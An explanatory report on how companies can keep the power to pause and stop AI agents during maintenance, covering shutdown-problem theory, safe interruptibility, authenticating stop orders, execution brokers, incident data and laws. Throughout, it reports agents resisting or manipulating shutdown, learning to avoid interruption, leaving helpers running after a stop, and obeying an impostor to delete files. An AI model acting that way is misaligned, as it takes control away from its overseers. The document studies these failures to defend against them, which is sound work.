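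Asking the human is better than acting alone as long as 8 − 14e exceeds 2, which means the human's error rate, e, is below about 43%. If the agent puts the probability of an intruder at 98%, acting alone is worth 9.2 and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.4e, so asking is better only if the human errs less than about 6% of the time.

Waiting also gives an intruder time to do damage. The last column of the table assumes that the intruder does damage of 0.5 for every minute the agent waits, and that the human errs 5% of the time.

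| Agent's probability of an intruder | Value of acting alone | Human error rate below which asking wins | Longest worthwhile wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.0 | 43% | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 6.0 | 25% | 5 minutes |
| 98% | 9.2 | 6% | 10 seconds |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 0.3% | None |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

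Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its value rises, E[π′] is the average of this over the agent's estimate, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the human's interventions depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. As the agent becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and the first term disappears, leaving only the loss from a human who sometimes errs.

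### Why the agent's own calculation is not enough

The agent makes this calculation with its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of an intruder at 98% when the evidence supports only 80%, and the human on call errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates an expected value of 9.2 for acting alone and 8.76 for asking, so it acts. With the correct probability, the expected value is 2 for acting alone and 6.6 for asking. Acting alone therefore loses 4.6 compared with asking, although the agent calculated a gain of 0.44.

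Errors of this size are realistic during maintenance. In the earlier example, the detector was 99% accurate, but only about 9% of its alarms were genuine because intrusions were so rare. Blocking without asking is then worth about −26, but an agent that mistakes the detector's accuracy for the probability of an intruder would put the value at +9.6. An overconfident agent also has no reason to ask the question that would expose its mistake.

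Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. Their model also assumes that the agent can learn about its goal only from the human's decision, and they concede that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

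Soares and colleagues had already given a cruder example of why doubt about goals is not enough. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be uncertain which drugs satisfy them most and want to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it would be uncertain about the drugs, not the goal.

The game therefore helps explain when an agent should consult somebody, but it is a poor basis for the power to stop the agent. The stop has to take effect regardless of the agent's estimate, because an administrator needs it most when the agent is confident and wrong, which is when the agent's calculation gives it the least reason to comply.

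### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility for the disposition that keeps human override possible. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken. It also preserves people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

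Keeping human override possible is easy with a simple program, which can't consider disabling its own off switch, but harder with an agent that can. Soares and colleagues thought penalties for bad behaviour were inadequate, because an agent with a reason to avoid correction will look for ways to avoid it that the penalties don't cover. They compared using penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no reason to avoid correction.

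Their first attempt gave shutdown a value of its own. Suppose finishing the sales report is worth 10 to the ticket company's agent, and there is a 50% chance it will be ordered to stop. The agent could instead do a slightly worse report, worth 9, and either reduce that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The best choice in each row of this illustration is in bold.

| Value the designers give to shutdown | Leave the order alone | Make it less likely | Make it more likely |
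| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

The agent will accept a loss to prevent shutdown if it values shutdown too little, or to provoke it if it values shutdown too much, perhaps by behaving so badly that somebody has to switch it off. It leaves the decision alone only when shutdown and continued operation are about equally valuable to it. In this example, any value for shutdown between 7.75 and 10.25 would work, but the less the agent has to give up to influence the order, the narrower that range becomes.

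It is hard to keep the value of continuing close to the value of shutting down, because the value of continuing changes as the work goes well or badly. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method adjusts for this automatically. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives a bonus equal to what it expected to achieve without the interruption, minus what it expects to get from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will shut down when told to and won't sacrifice anything to make that order more or less likely.

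They also prove that the agent won't give up anything to keep its off switch useful. Suppose the agent writes a helper program to copy files overnight. Making the helper obey stop orders takes a little extra effort, and the bonus compensates the agent in advance for any harm that results from skipping that step. The administrator could then stop the agent at 21:30 and find the helper still running.

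The second flaw is that, before the shutdown order comes, the agent plans as if no one will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin would then land heads in every case without a press, and because the agent counts only those cases, it would value this plan at 10 and arrange to be switched off whenever there is bad news.

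Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known method met all their requirements. Their proofs concern agents that maximise a single numerical goal, which is at best a loose description of a language model. Both flaws still suggest checks an administrator could run on any agent, especially whether a stop order also reaches the programs it has started.

### The shutdown problem and its critics

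The philosopher Elliott Thornley later made the difficulty more precise by asking for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or press it itself. Thornley assumes that the agent has preferences that are consistent in several standard ways, plans ahead, and doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. He proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects from carrying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome of stopping.

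Thorstad questions how much this implies about real agents. He mainly disputes the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it interferes. His dog drops something disgusting when told to, although it would rather eat it. He explains this by distinguishing what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers once he has asked. Likewise, an agent could prefer to finish a report but prefer to stop when told to. It could also consider tampering with the order bad in itself.

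He also questions the informal argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep operating. Agents can have several goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, so the conclusion depends on how much weight each goal has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to a formal argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It argues that what holds for most possible sets of values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

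These replies weaken the claim that resistance is inevitable, but they don't show that any particular agent has the preferences of Thorstad's dog. Administrators also have to worry about smaller acts of resistance than the theorists are debating. Thorstad mainly asks whether agents would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe, which would frustrate many of their own goals, whereas blocking a database upgrade would frustrate almost none. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. That was among the lowest rates for any misconduct the benchmark tested, but it would be intolerable on a production server.

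Benavoli and colleagues, whose proof Perez summarises, argue that no finite penalty can make disobeying a stop order always unacceptable, since a large enough reward for the task would outweigh it. They would rank the order above every other objective, so that no amount of uptime could compensate for ignoring it. This is close to what is needed in the overconfidence example. Their solution also requires surrounding systems that can tolerate the stop, and a half-upgraded database may not.

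Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends the more radical idea of an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off and do no further harm. The standard objection is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it looks. The objection seems strong for routine maintenance, because an agent managing a database would have a reason to cause an outage if that would get it switched off.

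Thorstad warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents perform worse. Whether a solution is worth the lost performance depends on what the agent can damage and how easily the company could stop it by other means, such as revoking its credentials.

### How a learner comes to avoid upgrades

An agent can also learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about off switches. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned the most. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for going out to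 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and neglect the more important job, although the human only meant to protect it from the rain.

Suppose the ticket company trains an agent that receives a reward of 1 for completing an upgrade and 0.6 for tidying log files. Administrators interrupt half of its upgrades to check something by hand, and the agent receives no reward for an interrupted upgrade. Whether the agent comes to avoid upgrades depends on how it learns from the interruptions.

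| Learning method | How it values starting an upgrade | Learned value | Preferred job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarsa | By the step that actually followed, including forced stops | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | Tidying logs |
| Q-learning | By the best step available next | 1 | Upgrades |

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not, in the long run, change what it learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They prove that Q-learning has this property but standard Sarsa does not. A small change fixes Sarsa by making it learn, after an interruption, from the action it would have chosen rather than the one people forced on it.

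The proof requires the interruption to be a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it does not appear to be a feature of the world. The agent must also get enough uninterrupted attempts. If administrators stopped every upgrade from the beginning, even a Q-learning agent would never learn the value of completing one. Orseau and Armstrong therefore raise the probability of interruption towards certainty only gradually.

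*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test. An agent crosses a grid towards a goal and may pass through a square that stops it half the time. It can also take a detour to press a button that disables the square. A safely interruptible agent ignores the button. Q-learning passes in principle, but Sarsa and policy-gradient methods do not. Policy-gradient methods adjust behaviour directly based on rewards, and developers commonly use them to train language models. The proof for Q-learning does not cover this kind of training, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safe.

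Rewarding something other than speed may help. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on a similar grid, using a supervisor's judgements of short clips of its behaviour. The supervisor never favoured a clip in which the agent avoided interruption. After 50 queries, the agent's preferred route never included the button in 100 trials. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of routes that include it could still be as high as 3%, and a grid with one button is far simpler than a company's network.

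Human override is more complicated with groups of agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies agents that people can interrupt independently of one another, and warns that interruptions may change what the group learns to do together.

Planned maintenance raises a problem that safe interruptibility doesn't solve and could make worse. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. With an upgrade due at midnight, it might start an eight-hour job at 23:55. Orseau and Armstrong mention interruptions scheduled for 2 a.m. every night as future work. They thought these might need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for the interruption as well as accept it.

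### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models mostly address the problem by describing the behaviour they want and training the model towards it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's reason, which is close to the first premise of the argument for override, is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken values without knowing it. Anthropic therefore doesn't want the commitment to depend on whether Claude finds the argument for it convincing.

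OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 version, relies more on a chain of command that ranks instructions by who gave them. It forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, including self-preservation and evading shutdown, and asks it to stay within an agreed scope when it works independently. Read narrowly, the ban on such goals would not cover an agent that ignores a stop order just to finish its report, which is the behavior the shutdown experiments mostly found. Preventing that behavior depends on the agent ranking the stop order above its task. Anthropic's wording covers this case more directly because it applies to resistance whatever the motive.

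Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Perez adds that the leading developers' safety frameworks, which govern the companies' own conduct, do not provide for halting a model that is already running. Both documents also deal mainly with the developer, the business that deploys the model and the person using it. The ticket company's database administrator may be none of these. If another department set up the agent, it could treat her order to stop as a message from an unknown person.

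## Who may override an agent, and how the agent can know

The case for human override assumes that the person giving the order is entitled to give it. At 00:10 the ticket company's defensive agent receives an order to stand down from the account of the administrator running the upgrade. An intruder with her password would send the same order, and so might a colleague with a grudge or a trainee who thinks the agent is faulty. An override that works for her can work for all of them, which is perhaps the objection to human override that is hardest to answer.

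### What makes an order legitimate

A computer checks whether an account has permission, not whether the person using it has authority. If a company dismisses an administrator on Friday and forgets to close her account, the computer will still accept her orders on Saturday. An order is legitimate only if the person giving it is the account's owner (identity), has a job that includes giving such orders (role), gives one that concerns systems within that job (scope), and gives it while the authority lasts (time).

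Suppose the order to stand down comes from a valid account at 03:10 on a Sunday. The hour breaks none of these conditions unless the company has restricted the role to office hours, which makes little sense for people who do maintenance at night. The hour is also only weak evidence that the order comes from an intruder. If one order in 1,000 comes from an intruder, and half of intruders' orders but only a tenth of genuine ones arrive at odd hours, the chance that this order is an intruder's is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0999), or about 0.5%. That might justify a phone call, but an agent that refused all such orders would refuse about 200 genuine ones for each intruder's.

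Two legitimate orders can also conflict. The database administrator tells the defensive agent to restore her account, while a security administrator who doesn't know about the upgrade tells it to keep the account suspended. Checking their credentials won't tell the agent whom to obey, because she is responsible for the database and he for the defences. If it followed the latest order, they would keep reversing each other. The company has to decide beforehand who has the final say during maintenance. Until that person answers, the agent should choose the action that is easier to reverse and tell both administrators about the conflict.

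California's rules for oil refineries show one way to divide such authority. Perez explains that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Under a similar rule, a ticket seller who saw bookings fail could ask for a halt, but only the administrator on duty could order it.

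Vendors and customers can disagree too. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should use the kill switch when AI is part of business software. A vendor may stop supplying its model, but that gives it no authority over the customer's database.

Withdrawing a model can still disrupt a customer badly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. A customer whose Fable agent was halfway through a migration would have had no say in the withdrawal. Such a customer needs a way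 to finish the work without the agent, whether or not the order was justified.

An insider who means harm can meet all four conditions. An administrator who decides to sabotage the company still has a genuine identity, the right role, and authority over the system at the time, and no credential contains information about her purpose.

### The stranger with the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with email and a chat account, and some had administrator rights. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its privileges at a stranger's request. According to Perez, the stranger had copied the owner's display name, and the agent inferred that he was its owner mainly from that name and the tone of the conversation, without checking further.

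The order therefore failed the condition of identity. A display name is hardly evidence of identity, because its user chooses it. The study defines an owner as the person who sets up an agent and controls its deployment, and treats everyone else who talks to it as a non-owner. It warns against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority, which is the mistake this agent made.

Asking for confirmation does not help if the agent asks the wrong person. The agent that disabled its email client to protect a secret was acting on a request from a non-owner. It warned her that the step was drastic and asked her twice to confirm. She approved both times, and the owner lost the agent's email. These agents readily asked people for instructions, even when told to work autonomously, but they did not reliably check whether the person had the authority to approve the action.

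The set-up made such failures more likely than they would be in a careful company. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software whose security advice is not to let several users share an agent, and the researchers deliberately went against that advice. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so an agent could have changed even a written rule to obey only its owner. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do.

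### Different orders need different proof

If a company demands strict proof for every order, it will stop its agents too slowly, but demanding little proof would let impostors take control of its systems. The company can avoid much of this problem by requiring less proof for an order to stop than for a grant of administrator's rights, because a false order to stop usually does far less harm.

Let q be the chance that an order comes from an impostor, L the loss if the agent obeys an impostor, and D the cost of delaying a genuine order while somebody checks it. Obeying at once costs qL on average, and checking first costs (1 − q)D, provided that the check catches every impostor. The agent should therefore obey at once when

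q < D / (D + L).

The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that a check takes ten minutes.

| Order | Loss if an impostor gives it | Cost of delaying a genuine order | Obey at once if the chance of an impostor is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent that writes sales reports | €200 | €1,000 | 83% |
| Leave the database server alone for an hour | €40,000 | €5,000 | 11% |
| Stop the defensive agent everywhere | €500,000 | €5,000 | 1% |
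| Delete the old copy of the bookings | €100,000 | €100 | 0.1% |
| Give an account administrator's rights | €1,000,000 | €50 | 0.005% |

The first row is for a reporting agent that is doing damage, which is usually why someone wants to stop it. Almost any employee should be able to stop it, and should know how. There is some evidence from escalators that knowing how matters. After the death at the station in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in the earlier accident. This is a single case, and the campaign may not have been the reason.

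The third row shows where the asymmetry fails. An intruder wants the defensive agent to stop, so a false stop there can do as much harm as a false grant of rights. Perez describes an earlier attack on a protective system, in which investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. The investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down, so the unwanted stop did less harm than the attack could have done unnoticed.

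Security vendors build self-protection for this reason, although it sometimes blocks real administrators. A narrower order can avoid this problem. Suppose the agent has just raised an alarm about the account that is telling it to stand down, and about 9% of such alarms are genuine, as in the earlier example of rare intrusions. The agent should check an order to stop everywhere, because 9% is far above the 1% threshold for that order. But it can immediately obey an order to leave one server alone for an hour, because the threshold for that order is 11%. The administrator can then continue her upgrade, and an impostor would gain much less than if the agent stopped everywhere.

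The asymmetry also fails when the agent controls something that can't safely stop halfway, or when an attacker can keep sending false stop commands until the company has no working agents. Limiting how much one person can stop, and for how long, reduces both risks.

### Asking a second person

Orders with a very low threshold, such as orders to grant rights, need a second person's confirmation. This confirmation is also the main protection against an insider, because a second person who knows the work can recognise a harmful order that meets every formal condition.

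The benefit of a second confirmation depends on how independent the two people are. If an intruder has a 1% chance of controlling any given administrator's account, the chance of controlling two unrelated accounts is 0.01%. But if both administrators sign in through the same directory and the intruder controls it, the second confirmation adds almost no protection. It is also weak if the second person approves out of habit. Someone who approves 30% of false orders without reading them stops only 70%, however secure the account.

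The request for confirmation should therefore go to a different person through a different channel, and the company, not the person who gave the order, should choose who that is. In the email case in *Agents of Chaos*, the agent broke this rule by going back to the same person in the same conversation. At the ticket company, the second person is asleep at midnight. The company can put somebody on call, or get confirmation on Friday for a list of Saturday's most dangerous steps, though advance confirmation won't cover an unexpected emergency.

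### Signed orders and an execution broker

A signed order gives much better evidence of identity than a name in a chat window. The administrator's device creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes a word of the order, the check fails. The order should also name the agent, the permitted action, the system and an expiry time, and carry a number that is valid only once. Otherwise an intruder could resend a stop order recorded during last year's upgrade.

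A signature proves only that someone used the key, not that the key's owner did so willingly or had authority for this action. The company still has to check the owner's role and scope of authority against its own records.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a design that checks most of these things outside the agent. They work on OpenKedge, a system for controlling agents that manage cloud infrastructure. In their design, the agent has no lasting credentials for changing production systems. It proposes an action, and a separate service issues a signed certificate if it approves. A broker, the only program able to carry out the action, checks the certificate immediately before acting. If the check passes, the broker creates a temporary credential for that action, uses it and records the result.

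The table applies the main checks to an agent that wants to restart a server on the night of the upgrade.

| What the broker checks | What it would catch |
| --- | --- |
| Signature | A forged certificate |
| Match between certificate and request | A certificate for restarting the web server, used on the database |
| Period of validity | A certificate from the afternoon that has expired |
| Revocation | A certificate issued before an administrator called a halt |
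| Present state of the system | A certificate that assumes the database is running, after someone has stopped it |
| Single use | A second restart with the same certificate |

Somebody calls a halt by advancing a counter, which invalidates every certificate issued under the old number. In tests, the broker began rejecting all old certificates after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. However, a temporary credential that the broker has already created for Amazon's cloud lasts 15 minutes and may remain usable, within its narrow limits, until it expires. The agent could also apply for a new certificate under the new number, so the approving service needs a record of the upgrade as well. He and Yu don't specify who may advance the counter, so a company using the design would have to decide who has that authority.

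They tested nine kinds of invalid request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker rejected every one. They chose the cases themselves and simulated the network failures in a test environment. The result also depends on the agent having no other way to reach the system. The checks typically added 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes. For a change in Amazon's cloud, they report 137 milliseconds in their tables and 195 in their conclusion. Either delay is trivial for a database restart.

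The broker cannot check whether an approved action is wise. If the approving service mistakenly certifies a restart during an upgrade, the broker will carry it out as long as the system's state hasn't changed since the approval. The design also has no rule for confirmation by a second person.

He and Yu built the broker to restrain agents, but the same arrangement suits orders that people give to agents. Perez argues that a stop command needs authentication, and that the checks and the means of stopping should work independently of the agent. The agent should not judge whether a valid command binds it or be able to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. On this view, the agent doesn't have to know who may override it, as long as it can't prevent the override once another system has verified the order.

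Attackers may then target that other system. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) warn that a compromised identity service can discard an owner's order to revoke an agent. They found that the strongest protection cut the service's capacity for its most common requests to about 1% of its former level.

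### Break-glass access

All these checks can fail when they are needed. At 00:30 the administrator's account may be suspended, the second person may not answer and the identity service may be down. Break-glass access is meant for such emergencies. Like the glass panel over a fire alarm, after which it is named, it isn't used for convenience, and anyone can see when it has been used.

An emergency account has to be independent of whatever it is meant to bypass. In Enriquez's test, Microsoft's software disabled every account on the network, and it could also have disabled an emergency account in the same directory. The ticket company could set up an account outside the directory, bar automatic defences from disabling it, and keep its hardware key in a safe. Because an intruder would want that account more than any other, its use should alert several people, and it should have only the rights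 needed to stop agents and restore access.

In the design by He and Yu, an authorised person signs an emergency order under a separate policy. The broker checks the signature against administrators' keys, acts only if the emergency policy allows the action, sends an alert and writes a permanent record. Agents never have access to these credentials. He and Yu also list administrators among the people who might attempt a malicious override.

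He and Yu describe this path but report no tests of it. The production system rejects changes from everyone except the broker, including people at ordinary workstations, to keep agents from bypassing it. He and Yu acknowledge that agents can't change anything while the broker is down. Since the broker also checks emergency orders, an administrator could be shut out during the same failure. A company that adopted the design would need another way in that doesn't depend on the broker, and would have to rehearse using it with the broker switched off.

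### What "The Law of Stop" found

Perez examines the power to stop an agent along four dimensions. Technical affordances are the available ways of stopping a system, and interruption authority is the right to use them. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop, and epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts. On the night of the upgrade, the database administrator has the relevant knowledge, the security team has authority over the defensive agent, and a vendor may control the model. Perez regards this division as typical of AI agents and proposes a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds everyone needed to stop the agent.

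His data cover some 1,400 incidents, which two language models coded from a public database. He excluded the cases in which AI was incidental, and in 241 of the remaining 1,213, people or machines had stopped the harmful system.

| How the system stopped | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
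| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Of the 972 incidents that were not stopped, 340 involved somebody who had a usable way to stop them and failed to use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The proportions reverse for autonomous systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The data therefore provide very little evidence about agents that manage databases.

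The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on how the system had stopped, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He also classed deepfakes and similar content as cases where legal authority was missing. Many of the 506 cases would have been in the other group if he had treated reliable screening as the missing element. The database probably understates the share of successful stops, because a stop that prevents harm seldom becomes a reported incident.

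### Which laws reach an operations agent

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly concern stopping a service or its use.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. The company that uses the system assigns the overseer, so the Act partly settles who may override the system. Under Article 26(5), the company must also suspend use when it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions may still create a risk. No public authority has the power to operate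 the stop control itself. The Act contains no procedure for checking that an order comes from the overseer.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover the ticket company's agents, because the Act's high-risk category mainly covers uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as hiring, credit and the safety of critical infrastructure.

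In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents defined in the bill. The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to IT Brew, a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting AI systems down. Neither bill had become law by early October, when Perez noted that Congress had enacted no rules for stopping AI.

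| Law or bill | Who could order a stop | Would it reach the ticket company's agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer whom the user company assigns | Probably not, unless the agent counts as high-risk |
| South Korea's informatization act | The head of any central government agency | Only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | Only after a serious incident |
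| AI Kill Switch Act (not in force) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Only indirectly, if an order affected the model it runs on |

None of these would give the ticket company's database administrator a right to override an agent set up by another department. Her employer gives her that right through her job description, its maintenance rules and its vendor contracts. The company can make the right easier to exercise by giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and credentials that expire, as specialists interviewed by IT Brew recommend. An administrator can then see which agent she is dealing with and who is responsible for it. If nobody renews the agent's credentials, it loses access without anyone having to prove who they are.

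## Pausing and stopping an agent during maintenance

A company that has decided who may override its agents also needs to give those people a way to do it. On the night of the upgrade, the ticket company's administrator wants every agent to leave the two database servers alone until she has finished. If an agent acts anyway, she has to stop it without damaging the data. By morning, the agents should be back at work with accurate information about the new system.

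### What a pause has to specify

A usable declaration of maintenance mode specifies who made it, which machines and actions it covers, why it was made, and when it ends. It also specifies what the agents may do in the meantime and how they return to normal work. An order to "pause the agents" leaves much of this unspecified.

At 22:45 the administrator might declare that until 08:00 no agent may start, stop or promote either database server or restore its settings. The defensive agent may call her about the account that runs the upgrade, but may not suspend that account. All agents may still take readings, write to their logs and send warnings. They keep their full powers over the web servers, which nobody is working on.

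The scope of a pause is easy to get wrong. Red Hat's *Administering the Self-Hosted Engine*, the manual for an older system that runs groups of virtual machines, describes two scopes. Local mode exempts one physical machine from hosting the Manager, the virtual machine that controls the others. Global mode stops the agents on every machine from monitoring the Manager, and Red Hat requires it for any upgrade that stops the Manager's main service. The ticket company needs something like global mode for its pair of databases, because if it paused only the primary, an agent could still promote the standby.

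Products also differ in what a paused agent may still do. Patroni still records the condition of each server and renews the lock that marks one of them as the primary. An administrator can order a restart or a switch to the other server by hand, but Patroni carries out no scheduled actions. This is sensible, since somebody may have scheduled an action weeks earlier and forgotten it. Microsoft's *Suspend monitoring temporarily by using maintenance mode* describes how Operations Manager, a monitoring product, suspends alerts, notifications and automatic responses. This prevents unnecessary alerts during maintenance, but it would also hide a real fault, such as a disk filling up. Microsoft therefore suggests pausing only the component under repair and continuing to monitor the rest of the machine.

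UiPath's *Maintenance Mode*, written for customers whose software robots do office work, describes a pause in two stages. In the first, Draining, the central server accepts no new jobs, pauses all schedules and signals running jobs to stop, while robots can still upload their logs. An administrator can kill jobs that take too long. Once all jobs have stopped, the administrator starts the second stage, Suspended, which cuts all communication between the robots and the server.

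| Product | What the pause suspends | What continues | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patroni | Automatic starts, promotions and demotions | Readings, warnings and manual orders | By hand |
| Red Hat, global mode | Monitoring of the Manager by all agents | Work on the Manager without interference | By hand |
| UiPath, Suspended stage | All contact between robots and server | Maintenance of the server | By hand |
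| Microsoft Operations Manager | Automatic responses, alerts and notifications | Monitoring of everything outside the chosen scope | At a set time or by hand |

Manuals explain how these modes should work, but not how many conflicts they prevent. A 2024 ticket, *Enable Patroni Maintenance Mode to prevent Postgres restarts during stress tests*, describes a small case. During a test with 200 simulated clients, the database cut their connections, and the log listed an "administrator command" as the cause. The team's solution was to pause Patroni during such tests so that it would not restart the database.

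A declaration also takes time to reach the agents, up to five minutes in Operations Manager. A request made on the machine itself can be lost, so Microsoft tells administrators to check the log for a confirming entry and repeat the request if there isn't one. The ticket company's administrator should likewise wait until every agent has confirmed the pause before working on the database.

### Every program that can end the pause

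At Reddit, the engineers' pause failed because a package manager reversed it. A pause meant to keep the old database server down, for example, works only if every program that can start the server is blocked from doing so and no program cancels the pause. If five programs could start the server or cancel the pause, and each independently did neither on 98% of nights, the pause would fail on almost one night in ten.

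At the ticket company, the first group might include Patroni, the operating system's startup service, a language-model agent and, if the database runs in a container, Kubernetes. A configuration manager belongs to the second group. *Add sleep-forever / Patroni pause*, a 2025 request from the database support company Percona, shows that one database can have several programs from the first group. Percona's support staff needed to stop a PostgreSQL database for maintenance without its container restarting. The request also covers a Patroni pause, because two separate programs can restart the same database.

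According to Google Cloud's documentation, a customer can pause an upgrade of a group of Kubernetes machines by cancelling it partway through. But if automatic upgrades are still on, the service may schedule the group again and upgrade the remaining machines. An administrator who cancelled because the new version was faulty would also have to turn off automatic upgrades.

Restarting a program can also end a pause if the program stores the pause only in memory. UiPath's maintenance mode stays on through restarts and upgrades until somebody switches it off. The ticket company could keep its pause in one record that all the agents read and the configuration manager enforces. It can check this easily on a test system by declaring a pause, stopping the database, restarting everything else and waiting to see whether the database starts again.

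### When the pause should expire

If a pause expires too early, the agents resume work during the upgrade. If it lasts too long, a server could fail on Sunday afternoon and no agent would repair it. Suppose, for example, that the upgrade starts at 23:00 and usually finishes at 02:30, but runs until 04:00 in 20% of cases and until 07:00 in 10%.

| Pause expires at | Chance that agents wake mid-upgrade | Average unguarded time, if only the expiry ends the pause | The same, if the administrator ends it on finishing nine times out of ten |
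| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 03:00 | 30% | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 05:00 | 10% | 1 hour 57 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 08:00 | 0% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 29 minutes |

The late expiry does worse in the third column than in the fourth, so the administrator should end the pause herself and rely on the expiry only on nights when she forgets. The risk of a chance failure during the unguarded time is also small. If a server fails by chance once in 1,000 hours, the risk of a failure in 4 hours and 45 minutes is about 0.5%, far below a 30% chance of an agent interfering with the upgrade. Pausing a defensive agent is riskier than this comparison suggests, because intruders can choose when to attack.

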